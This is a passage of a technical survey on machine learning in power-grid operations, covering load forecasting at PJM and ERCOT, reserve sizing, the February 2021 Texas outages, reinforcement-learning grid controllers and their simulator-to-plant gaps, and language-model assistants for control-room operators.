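*Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) tests a plain neural network, two neural networks designed for sequences, and XGBoost as possible replacements for PJM's hourly load forecast. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the ones before it. The team trained the models on the previous seven years of data and tested them month by month from April 2023 to May 2024.

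XGBoost was much faster than the neural networks and slightly more accurate. In two comparisons across all of PJM, it reduced the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, from 1,909 to 1,523 MW (20%) and from 1,835 to 1,267 MW (31%). The forecast it improved on was already within about 2% of average load. Wu and colleagues do not say whether XGBoost was given the weather forecasts available at the time or the weather that actually occurred. If it was given the actual weather, part of the gain would disappear in operation.

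Simple forecasting methods can outperform newer or more complicated ones. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for ERCOT Short Term Load Forecasting* (2025), a Virginia Tech study, found that generalized additive models consistently outperformed the other models tested on Texas demand. These models add together a smooth curve for each input, such as temperature or hour of the day.

XGBoost improved the forecast in every large PJM zone except Dominion, in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Average data-center demand there rose from 2.7 GW in 2022 to 3.2 GW in 2023, while demand in the rest of PJM gradually declined. A decision tree predicts by averaging past cases that resemble the present one. If demand on a mild Tuesday is now higher than on any similar Tuesday in the records, the average will be too low. The model also received the latest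 demand and the previous day's demand, which would have helped it follow the growth, but not enough to improve the forecast.

The team added a second, weaker XGBoost model that predicts the first one's error from the hour and the size of the forecast. Adding that prediction to the forecast removed much of the bias. The corrected forecast was the most accurate in all four comparisons for Dominion. In one of them, its error was 243 MW, compared with 313 MW for the uncorrected XGBoost forecast and 256 MW for the existing forecast. The second model learns from past errors, so it can account for steady growth better than for a sudden increase in demand when a large data center connects.

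### Batteries, crypto mines and data centers

ERCOT also uses machine learning to forecast the energy stored in batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines. Both quantities hardly mattered on the Texas grid a decade ago. The software averages the forecasts of seven models, six built from decision trees and one using support vector regression. An LSTM neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The forecasts cover the next two hours, the next day and the next week.

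In a typical week, the average error was 6.23% for stored energy and 6.62% for the flexible loads. From 4 to 7 p.m., however, the error for the flexible loads was 16%, or about 450 MW. A large error is a problem in those hours because solar output is falling and supplies can be tight. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, explains that miners cut their consumption when prices spike, often as solar output falls. To predict the miners' consumption, the software would need an accurate price forecast.

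The models retrain every day on only the previous ten days of data. This helps them keep up with a fast-growing load, but a model trained on ten mild days in January has no example of a cold snap.

Large customers also try to avoid using power during the highest peak of each month from June to September, because their transmission charges depend on how much they use at those four times. A peak forecast can therefore prevent the peak by prompting these customers to cut back. Butler concludes that ERCOT should predict when market participants expect a peak, rather than when the true peak will occur. His team was developing a statistical model that groups past hours by how much spare generation the grid had and records how far the miners cut back in each group. In June 2025, the team still had to add it to the control-room tools.

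Data centers pose a different problem because their owners' building plans matter more than the weather. In early 2025, the operating data centers that Butler counted had approval for 2,805 MW but had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, so using the approved figure would have doubled the forecast. The gap could become much larger. Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability organization, lists 47,783 MW of new large loads that utilities expect by the summer of 2030. More than half of that, 28,223 MW, has no signed connection agreement and depends on a letter from a utility officer expressing confidence in the project. Machine learning is unlikely to help much because there has been no comparable building boom to train on.

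The table separates the tools in use from the trials.

| Operator and tool | Models | Reported error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, demand | Neural networks and linear regression | Under 3% in February 2021, without the blackout days | In operation |
| ERCOT, battery energy | Average of seven models, plus an LSTM | 6.23% | In operation |
| ERCOT, large flexible loads | Same | 6.62%; 16% in the early evening | In operation |
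| ERCOT, price anomalies | Statistical tests and several learned models | None given | In development in August 2025 |
| PJM, demand | Neural networks and searches for similar days | 1,835 and 1,909 MW | In operation |
| PJM, demand | XGBoost | 1,267 and 1,523 MW | Tested in 2024 |
| PJM, power exchanged with neighboring grids | XGBoost | None given | Abandoned |

### How much reserve covers the error

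ERCOT (2021) defines its hourly wind forecast as the output that the wind farms have a 50% chance of exceeding. The forecast will therefore be too high about half the time even if it is perfectly calibrated, and other generators have to make up the difference. The amount of reserve needed depends on how large the errors usually are.

Take an evening with a demand forecast of 60,000 MW and a typical error, or standard deviation, of 1,800 MW. The wind forecast is 15,000 MW with a typical error of 1,500 MW. If the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the combined error is

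$$\sigma=\sqrt{1{,}800^2+1{,}500^2}\approx 2{,}340\ \text{MW}$$

This is less than the sum of the errors, 3,300 MW, because they sometimes cancel. A reserve of two standard deviations, about 4,690 MW, leaves a 2.3% chance of a shortfall. If extreme cold doubles the demand error to 3,600 MW, the combined error rises to 3,900 MW and the same reserve leaves about an 11% chance of a shortfall. Bringing the risk back to 2.3% would take a reserve of 7,800 MW.

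Both assumptions are optimistic. A cold front can raise demand and ice up wind turbines at the same time, so the errors may add up instead of canceling. With a correlation of 0.5 between underestimating demand and overestimating wind, the 11% becomes 15%. A steady bias is also harmful. If the demand forecast were on average 2,000 MW too low, as could happen where data centers are growing quickly, the chance of a shortfall would be about 12.5% even with the normal spread of errors. Real forecasts also tend to have more extreme errors than a normal distribution predicts.

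A 2.3% risk in every hour would mean about 200 hours a year in which the reserve ran out. Operators can accept this risk only because running out of reserve does not immediately cause a blackout. They can import power, pay customers to use less, or start more generators if they see the error coming.

ERCOT uses its record of past forecast errors instead of assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. Its draft rules for 2026 (ERCOT, 2025) base the upward part of regulation, its fastest reserve for routine imbalances, on the 95th percentile of net-load forecast errors in the same month of the previous two years. This method reflects the actual distribution of those errors, but two years of records will usually not include a storm that comes once a decade.

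Slower reserves cover errors over several hours. One, non-spinning reserve, consists of offline generators that can connect within 30 minutes and run for at least an hour, according to S&P Global. For 2025, ERCOT (2024) set the overnight amount based on errors in forecasts made four hours ahead. Mago (2025), in *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*, then proposed a probabilistic model that would buy more reserve for risky hours and less for safe ones. The Texas regulator approved it in November 2025.

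ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026), a notice from July 27, reports that the new model had underestimated the uncertainty in net load because of errors in processing and aligning the forecast-error data and problems in the optimization. ERCOT had therefore been buying less of two kinds of reserve than its approved method appeared to require. It asked the regulator for an exception in August, according to ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update* (2026), and issued new quantities for September onward.

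In the example above, underestimating the combined error by 20% would cut the reserve to about 3,750 MW and raise the chance of a shortfall from 2.3% to 5.5%. Operators would find this mistake hard to notice because either reserve is enough in most hours. The reserve is also the usual protection against forecast errors, and here it would be too small because it was miscalculated.

Even a correct model does not determine how much risk to accept. *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies* (Mago, 2026) describes a plan to compare possible criteria by the amount of reserve they require, its estimated cost and the modeled risk.

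### Texas in February 2021

The February 2021 winter storm in Texas is a test of this arithmetic. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives the state's typical winter peak as 57 GW, its extreme winter peak as 67 GW and the actual peak as 69 GW. By those figures, demand peaked only 2 GW above the extreme case, well within the reserve in the example.

But 69 GW is the demand that ERCOT managed to serve. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the federal inquiry into the storm, puts the record at 69,871 MW on the evening of February 14, a few hours before ERCOT began disconnecting customers. It estimates that without those cuts, demand would have peaked at 76,819 MW on February 15, almost 10 GW above the extreme-winter figure of 67 GW, which was therefore far too low as a seasonal planning scenario.

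The short-term forecasts were much better:

| Forecast made | Error for the February 15 peak | Approximate shortfall in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | −8.95% | 6,900 MW |
| 4 days ahead | −4.60% | 3,500 MW |
| 3 days ahead | −4.12% | 3,200 MW |
| 2 days ahead | −0.36% | 280 MW |
| 1 day ahead | −0.05% | 40 MW |

An error as small as 40 MW is partly luck, and the figure depends on an estimate of what disconnected customers would have used, which nobody could measure. Still, ERCOT clearly knew two days ahead roughly how much power Texans would want. The forecast for MISO South, a neighboring region centered on Louisiana, was almost 18% too low five days ahead, but its error fell to about 1% by the day before.

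The early misses mattered somewhat because some generators need more than 24 hours to start. But many generators then failed while running or trying to start. From the morning of February 15 to the early afternoon of February 17, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable, almost nine times the combined forecast error in the extreme-cold example. Across Texas and the neighboring regions, freezing equipment caused 44% of outages, output reductions and failed starts, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused 31%. Of the outages from freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum that the unit's owner had said it could handle.

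More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. Better demand forecasting would have prevented very little of this. Forecasting the generator failures might have helped more, and ERCOT's 2025 white paper lists that as a possible use of machine learning. But the unplanned outages in the affected region were more than four times as large as those in 2011, the previous worst cold-weather event, so a model trained on earlier winters would have had no comparable event to learn from.

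The storm also made forecast accuracy harder to measure. ERCOT reported errors below 3% for February 2021 at three, six and roughly 24 hours ahead, but only after excluding February 15 to 19. ERCOT was restricting electricity use on those days, so the meters recorded less than people would otherwise have used. Excluding those days was reasonable, and it would be just as important when retraining a model, which could otherwise learn that demand falls in extreme cold.

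### Competing models, operators and load shedding

Using several models protects against a bad forecast only if the models can be wrong in different ways. ERCOT's four in-house runs share one demand model, so a wide spread between them reflects uncertainty about the weather. A mistake in how the model relates weather to demand would affect all four runs, and the spread would not reveal it. PJM's mixture of neural networks and searches for similar days is more varied, but both methods rely on past data, little of which is relevant when the weather is unprecedented.

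Operators choose which model to use and can adjust its forecast. PJM's dispatchers adjust the forecast throughout their shifts, with support from a forecasting team that reviews the errors every day. A rule revision that an ERCOT committee endorsed in 2020 requires ERCOT staff to explain why they selected a particular model. ERCOT usually used one model for a whole day, but in the week before the 2021 blackouts it used different models for different hours. PJM's 2023 overview does not show how accurate the forecasts were before and after the dispatchers' adjustments, so it is hard to say how often the adjustments help.

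ERCOT also deliberately publishes forecasts that generally exclude the reductions large customers may make on days when supply is tight, so that those customers can see the shortage coming and respond to it. If they do respond, demand comes in below the forecast, which counts as an error under the usual accuracy score even though the forecast served its purpose.

People also have to notice when a model goes out of date. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, report that weekday peaks in PJM fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, during the first pandemic restrictions. A forecast based on earlier years would have been too high, which wastes money on unneeded generators but is safer than a forecast that is too low. Gradual decline is harder to catch because there is no obvious day to retrain the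 model or fall back on an older one. PJM abandoned its XGBoost forecast of power exchanged with neighboring grids, despite very good results for some connections, because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. That was probably the right decision for a tool that feeds into grid operations.

When forecasts, operators and reserves all fall short, the remaining protection is load shedding, in which operators order utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. In Texas, ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. on February 15, which let it call on customers who had agreed to cut their use. It ordered the first 1,000 MW of disconnections at 1:20 a.m. Generators kept failing, and at one point the operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire system.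 They prevented this, but by 7 p.m. the ordered disconnections had reached 20,000 MW.

Load shedding works whether the shortage comes from a bad forecast, a frozen power plant or anything else. It can also make a shortage worse. In 2021, some disconnections cut power to natural gas facilities that supplied the generators. Choosing what to disconnect is hard under time pressure, and PJM has studied whether machine learning could help. After a 2022 storm put 16 of PJM's transmission lines or other facilities out of service at once, researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses a clustering algorithm to suggest which local circuits to cut. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues report that if PJM adopted the method, an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out.

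## Learned control of voltage and power flow on the grid

Researchers have trained software to adjust voltages on the transmission grid, reroute power or disconnect customers in an emergency. Most of the published results come from simulation, but one project, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, reached a working control center.

Much of the research concerns voltage. Each part of a grid has a nominal voltage, such as 220 kV. Engineers express the actual voltage as a fraction of it, so 1.05 "per unit" means 5% above nominal. Low voltage can stall motors and, in the worst case, spread until part of the grid collapses. High voltage damages insulation. A regulator on each large generator holds its voltage at a setpoint. Operators can change those setpoints, switch in capacitors to raise the voltage nearby, or switch in reactors to lower it.

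Experienced operators know which way each action will push the voltage, but *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that they find it much harder to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual state. Engineers therefore simulate the worst expected conditions in advance and write the remedies into decision tables. If conditions turn out differently, the remedy may be too cautious or too weak. A learned controller could instead choose an action based on current conditions.

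### Grid Mind

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed such a controller, called Grid Mind, in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worked at GEIRI North America, a research institute in California, with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China.

The state consists of the power flows on lines and transformers and the voltage at each bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect. An action gives every generator one of five voltage setpoints between 0.95 and 1.05, so five generators have up to 3,125 combinations. The reward is highest when every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05, lower when some are outside that range, and lowest when the simulated grid fails. The score for a run is the average reward over its steps, so software that fixes the problem in one step scores higher than software that needs two.

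Grid Mind was designed to recommend an action to operators and show them the expected result. The operators would verify the action before anything changed.

The team tested the software on a standard model with 14 buses, using 10,000 random conditions in which each load varied between 80% and 120% of normal. In a second test, they also disconnected one of four lines at random. After several hundred practice runs, the software fixed most cases in fewer than two steps. The simulation compared steady states and left out the seconds in between, when voltages swing and equipment may trip.

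The task was also easier than it looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the changes in load never pushed a voltage too low. Even with all loads at 120%, the lowest voltage was about 1.01 per unit. The problem was that the model starts with three generators set above the limit of 1.05 per unit. The agent had learned two sets of setpoints that worked in every scenario, and an engineer could have specified these without machine learning.

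### The prototype in Jiangsu

A harder test began in November 2019, when the same institute and State Grid's Jiangsu company installed a prototype in the company's control center. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on the high-voltage network of the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants.

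Every five minutes, the prototype received a snapshot of the grid from the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control it. The agent chose a voltage setpoint for each power plant. Its aim was to reduce the energy lost as heat in the lines while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 and no line above its rating. The reward was

$$r=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{O}{10}-\dfrac{V}{100} & \text{if a line or voltage is outside its limits}\\[4pt] 50-1000\,\Delta & \text{if losses fall }(\Delta<0)\\ -100 & \text{if losses rise by 2\% or more}\\ -1-50\,\Delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

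where Δ is the relative change in losses, and *O* and *V* measure how far lines and voltages exceed their limits. A setting that cuts losses by 3.6% without breaking a limit scores 50 + 36 = 86. One that raises losses by 1% scores −1.5.

The penalty for breaking a voltage limit is mild. If a single 220 kV bus reaches 1.08 per unit, the formula gives about −0.5 with voltages in kilovolts and almost zero with voltages per unit. Both scores are better than the −1.5 for a small rise in losses within all the limits. The agent's main incentive to avoid violations is the bonus of 50 or more that it would otherwise miss. That may work well in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limits, so a separate check on each action is important. A patent from the project, *Multi-Objective Real-Time Power Flow Control Method Using Soft Actor-Critic* (2022), includes a module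 that verifies control actions, separate from the one that carries them out.

Between December 3, 2019 and January 13, 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The agent found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by 3.64% on average. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent fixed 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five.

These are good results, though Diao and colleagues describe them as numerical simulations in a real-time environment. A power-flow program calculated the voltages and flows that each action would produce. This most closely resembles shadow mode, in which software makes decisions from live data but doesn't control the equipment. The 2020 paper doesn't say whether operators applied any of the settings, though it lists coordination with human operators among the difficulties the team met.

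It is also unclear whether the test cases were new to the agent. The team duplicated the snapshots, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If they split the copies at random, most test snapshots also had a copy in the training set. The real-time figure of 99.41% may come from a fairer test, since the team retrained the agents twice a week as new data arrived, but the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. Forty-two days contain about 12,100 five-minute intervals, so about 40% of them are missing. If they are missing because the power-flow program could not solve them, they may include the hardest conditions.

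The saving is relative to the losses before each action, and a conventional optimization program might have achieved a similar saving. Diao and colleagues argue that the full optimization problem is too hard to solve reliably in real time and that nearly all vendors use a simplified version, whereas a trained agent responds in under 20 milliseconds. But new snapshots arrive only every five minutes, which leaves time for a much slower calculation. The financial benefit is also small, because if a network loses 2% of the power it carries, cutting those losses by 3.64% saves about 0.07% of that power.

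In December 2020 the team reported that a closed-loop pilot was under way, in which the learned software would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. This would be real control of a transmission grid, but the paper gives no results from the pilot.

### Wrong models and missing lines

An agent trained in simulation has to cope with errors in the simulator and with power lines that go out of service after training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied both problems in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Several of them worked at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six northeastern US states. All the tests were simulations, despite the paper's title.

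For the first problem, they trained agents on models with wrong values for the lines' impedance, which determines how power divides among them, and then had the agents control an accurate model. In the worst case, every line had a random error of up to 20% in either direction. On a 200-bus model of Illinois, the agents still corrected voltages in close to the minimum number of steps, though the errors had some effect on how well they reduced losses. Voltage control seems to tolerate this kind of mistake. Operators also have to deal with frozen measurements and with breakers that the model shows as closed when they are open, but the test included neither.

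For the second test, the team used ISO New England's own model, simplified to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches (lines and transformers). They trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two branches, then tested it on ten outages not used in training. Over 5,000 scenarios, it corrected every voltage violation in one step. This is much better evidence than the 14-bus test, but 3,400 branches can fail in about 5.8 million pairs. Nobody can test them all, and ten outages show little about how the agent would handle the rare combinations that cause most trouble.

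Shi and colleagues also looked at equipment wear. To fix each case on the Illinois model, one agent moved an average of 16 tap changers, the mechanical switches that adjust a transformer's voltage ratio. Its reward did not discourage unnecessary moves. When the team added a reward for leaving equipment alone, the average fell to about 11.

A reward can also leave out a more serious problem, such as overloaded lines. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operational data from the East China Grid to train agents that change generators' output after a disturbance. Three of the agents solved every frequency problem in the tests, but lines were still overloaded afterward in 68, 86 and 16 cases, respectively. Extra generation can restore the balance between supply and demand and still put more power on some lines than they can carry.

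### Rerouting power

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, without adjusting any generator's output. Power divides among parallel paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, so if one of two paths has twice the impedance of the other, it carries a third of the power. Splitting a substation into two nodes changes the paths, and it costs almost nothing because operators only have to open and close breakers.

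The hard part is choosing among the many options. A substation's equipment connects to conductors called busbars. If a substation has two busbars and a total of ten lines, generators and loads to assign to them, there are 2⁹ = 512 distinct arrangements. Two such substations have more than 260,000 combined arrangements.

In Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions run with the French transmission operator RTE, entrants submit software that has to keep a simulated grid running as demand and generation change and lines go out of service. The competitions gave researchers a common test for a problem they could not safely practice on a real grid, although a blackout in the simulation only ends the run.

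*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a controller that does nothing while the grid is in a target state, which prevents needless switching. When the grid is not in that state, an agent chooses an action. All the rewards that accumulate while the controller is idle count toward the agent's last action, so a change that keeps the grid stable for many steps gets more credit than one that helps briefly. However, the controller cannot prepare for trouble unless the target state includes a safety margin.

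### Emergency control and HADREC

Some emergencies develop too fast for these methods. After a short circuit, motors that have slowed down draw heavy current, which can keep the voltage low even after the fault has cleared. Disconnecting some customers within seconds may let the voltage recover. This load shedding is local and has to happen much faster than the earlier load shedding in Texas, which made up for missing generation across the state.

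The US project HADREC (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control) trained software for emergency grid control from 2019 to 2022. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led the project, working with Google, the software company V&R Energy and the utility PacifiCorp. A related paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020), describes a reward based on how voltages recover after a fault and how much load the software sheds. The reward also falls if the software tries to shed load at a bus where none is left.

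One of the training methods was augmented random search. It makes small random changes δ to the policy's weights θ, tries each change in both directions, and moves the weights toward whatever scored better:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k$$

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores with the change added and subtracted, *N* is the number of changes tried, and α sets the step size. The full method adds some refinements. Each trial is a separate simulation, so a supercomputer can run many at once, which helps when the simulated grid has thousands of buses.

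Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports tests on a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid and then on a model of a real 20,000-bus system. The team also built a hybrid controller that switches between the learned policy and conventional rules depending on conditions, and tested it on 110 versions of the Texas grid, including 20 extreme faults. The hybrid design is sensible, but its performance depends on how well it detects when the learned policy is unreliable.

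Using PacifiCorp's models and data, the laboratory found that response time improved by about 20% over "today's industrial application" and "tripped generator output" improved by 70%, which presumably means that less generation disconnected. The same summary also says the technology can cut emergency response from minutes to seconds, which is far more than a 20% improvement. The two claims probably use different baselines, with the larger gain measured against manual response.

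Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) presented HADREC as a decision-support tool for operators, who now work from alarms. This fits how control rooms operate but limits the tool's benefit in the fastest emergencies, because an operator has no time to read and judge a recommendation if the voltage will collapse in ten seconds.

The table shows how close each project came to a live grid.

| Project | What the software sets | Status of the published results |
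|---|---|---|
| Grid Mind, 2019 | Generator voltages | Simulated, on 14 buses |
| Jiangsu prototype, 2019–2020 | Generator voltages | Calculated from live snapshots, close to shadow mode |
| Jiangsu pilot, 2020 | Capacitors and reactors | Closed loop under way in December 2020, no results in the paper |
| East China study, 2022 | Generator output | Simulated, from operational data |
| HADREC, 2019–2022 | Load shedding and other emergency actions | Simulated, with a utility's models and data |
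| ISO New England study, 2024 | Voltage controls | Simulated, including the operator's own model |
| Learning to Run a Power Network | Mainly substation connections | Simulated |

### Why the grid is slower to adopt closed-loop control

Google's cooling controller went from recommendations to direct control in about two years. A data center has one owner, who pays for mistakes and keeps the savings, and its servers take a while to overheat. On the grid, when a line overloads and its protective relay disconnects it, the power moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Anderson and colleagues explain that such a cascade can end in a regional blackout. Operators have 15 minutes to correct a violation of the most critical limits, by shedding load if necessary. A fallback controller is less useful on the grid than in cooling because a bad command may set off a cascade before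 the fallback takes over.

Speed is only part of the explanation, because the Jiangsu agent worked at a five-minute pace, which leaves time for a power-flow program and perhaps a person to check each setting. The harder problem is predicting how the software will behave on the worst days. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform one, so operational records contain few examples. Simulators can produce more, but only of the failures that engineers think to include. Average success rates don't help much either. If the Jiangsu agent failed on 0.59% of snapshots, that was about 43 cases in six weeks, and it matters a great deal whether they occurred on quiet nights or when the grid was under stress.

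Control of the grid is also divided among many organizations. North America has 18 reliability coordinators, each with the highest authority over its region, and 180 transmission operators under them. Automatic systems make some adjustments, such as correcting generator output to hold the frequency steady, but people take most control actions. They often coordinate by voice with other control rooms and with field crews, who may have to drive to a substation and turn a crank. Software that calculates the best action in 20 milliseconds can't speed up much of this coordination and field work.

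The rules reflect this arrangement. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards and certifies operators. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a presentation on the control room of the future, states that decision-making, including the final decision, belongs to NERC-certified operators rather than the AI. The standards evidently allow some automation, since automatic frequency control already runs in closed loop. But a learned controller that chooses among lines, generators and customers would take over decisions that operators are certified to make.

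Cassiadoro and colleagues, drawing on decades of control-room experience, say that a new tool must address a real problem, give accurate and unambiguous answers, be available around the clock, and let staff take manual control if it malfunctions. They see repetitive tasks as good candidates for at least partial automation, partly because boredom leads to mistakes. Routine voltage adjustment is more repetitive than emergency load shedding, so the Jiangsu pilot, with its small zone and simple devices, looks like a reasonable place to start.

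### Language models as advisers

Since about 2024, some interest has moved to assistants based on large language models. These have the least authority and address a different problem. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and operators have to work out what happened from several displays and many written procedures.

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduces eGridGPT, a platform that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed for this purpose. The earlier presentation by Choi and colleagues outlines how such an assistant would work. Developers tune a language model on reliability standards and operators' notes. The model proposes a response to a problem, and a digital twin (a simulation of the network fed with live measurements) tests it. A display that adapts to the question then shows the recommendation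 to the operator, who decides what to do.

The simulation step is essential because a language model can produce fluent advice that is physically wrong. A digital twin would catch a suggestion that overloads a line. It would be less likely to catch a mistake caused by errors in its own data, such as a wrong breaker status, and it cannot detect whether the model has misread a procedure. Choi and colleagues list hallucination, data quality and the lack of certification for AI among the obstacles, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

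They are more optimistic about staffing, arguing that pretrained models make utilities less dependent on AI experts. That may be true of building a tool, but someone still has to check that it stays accurate as the grid and procedures change. PJM gave up a promising forecast because it had no staff for that kind of work.

Grid operators' first uses of language models are more modest. ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from a network of system operators, describes tools for building custom assistants that answer employees' questions about company policies, desk procedures and protocols. Research on AI as decision support for operations was still at the scoping stage, according to the brief. An assistant that finds the right page of a procedure can save time during a disturbance, and the operator can check its answer by reading the page.

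## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

Researchers have tested most learned grid controllers only in simulation, so it is unclear how well they would work on real equipment. The heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory provides more direct evidence because a learned policy ran both in a simulator and on the plant. Lademann and colleagues analyzed that deployment in May 2026.

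### From the simulator to the plant in Darmstadt

The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a gas boiler. It also has a storage tank that the software can charge and discharge, and a buffer tank that the software affects only indirectly. Water at the top of the buffer tank should be 70 °C while the factory is producing and 55 °C when only the building needs heat. Electricity prices vary by hour, so a good controller would run the units when prices are high and store the heat for later.

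| Measure | Old rules, simulated (90 days) | Learned, simulated (90 days) | Old rules, plant (3 days) | Learned, plant (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Running time, as a measure of wear, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
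| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation, but on the plant it cost about 4% more than the old rules. A 4% difference over three days could be chance. The temperature result is harder to attribute to chance, because the old rules had the same shortfall in simulation and on the plant, while the learned controller's rose from 0.9 °C to 3.5 °C. The study lists wear among the measures on which the learned controller did worse on the plant, but its figures show longer running times there, which are better for the equipment.

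Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the simulator and the plant rather than from unfamiliar demand. The team gave both controllers the same production schedule, heat demand and electricity demand on the plant, and outdoor weather hardly affects this network. However, the tanks started at different temperatures.

The simulator's errors of 5% to 6% were in total energy, and a simulator can get the total nearly right while getting the temperature wrong at a particular hour. Several parameters also reached the edge of their permitted ranges during calibration. This can happen when one parameter compensates for an error elsewhere, for example when a heat-loss figure is too high because a sensor reads low.

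The size of the error also varies between tests. Lademann, Clement and colleagues report in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that, over 24 hours under the conventional controller, a simulator of the same network used 13.3% less electricity and 11.6% less gas than the real system. A learned policy operates the tanks and units differently, so it can lead the plant into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator.

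It is unclear whether the loss of performance is specific to reinforcement learning (RL). According to *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the team also ran model-predictive control (MPC) and a market-based controller, in which software agents bid against each other, on the real network, but the May study compares the learned controller only with the old rules.

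### What the team solved, and what it did not

The team achieved stable operation by replacing continuous setpoints with a few fixed options taken from the old rules and by blocking any command that would stop a combined heat and power unit within three hours of starting. These measures also limited the possible savings, since the best setting may not be among the options. The old rules took over only when temperatures left a wide range. In production mode, the middle of the buffer tank could fall to 45 °C before that happened, so customers could get water well below the 70 °C target.

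Missing measurements remained a problem. Hot water floats on cold water in a tank, and each tank had only three temperature sensors. If the top sensor reads 70 °C and the middle one 45 °C, the boundary between hot and cold could be anywhere between them. With evenly spaced sensors, an estimate of the stored hot water could be off by up to about a third of the tank. The team also withheld some readings, such as gas and electricity use, because most factories lack them. Lademann and colleagues also name faulty sensors as a source of uncertainty but do not measure their effect.

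Delay caused trouble mainly because training discounted later rewards. If stored heat saves money only eight hours later, the saving comes 160 three-minute steps after the decision. It then counts for only 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 20% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 85% with a factor of 0.999. The team tuned the discount factor and judged the candidates on undiscounted rewards, but still concluded that the final policy gave too little weight to the future. The policy also had no forecasts of demand or prices, and the reward may have put too little weight on long-term savings.

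The resulting policy used the storage tank constantly, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second combined heat and power unit. This kept the network stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. The policy behaved the same way in simulation, so this weakness came from its training rather than from the move to the plant.

A reward can also be wrong because people cannot fully state what they want. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial of a learned controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The occupants reported discomfort three times. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that time.

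The three-day trial did not cover changes in equipment. Over time, machines lose efficiency, owners add components, and electricity tariffs change. Each change may require adjusting the simulator, retraining the policy and retuning the learning algorithm, which is a lot of work for a network with only four controllable devices.

### When a rough simulator is good enough

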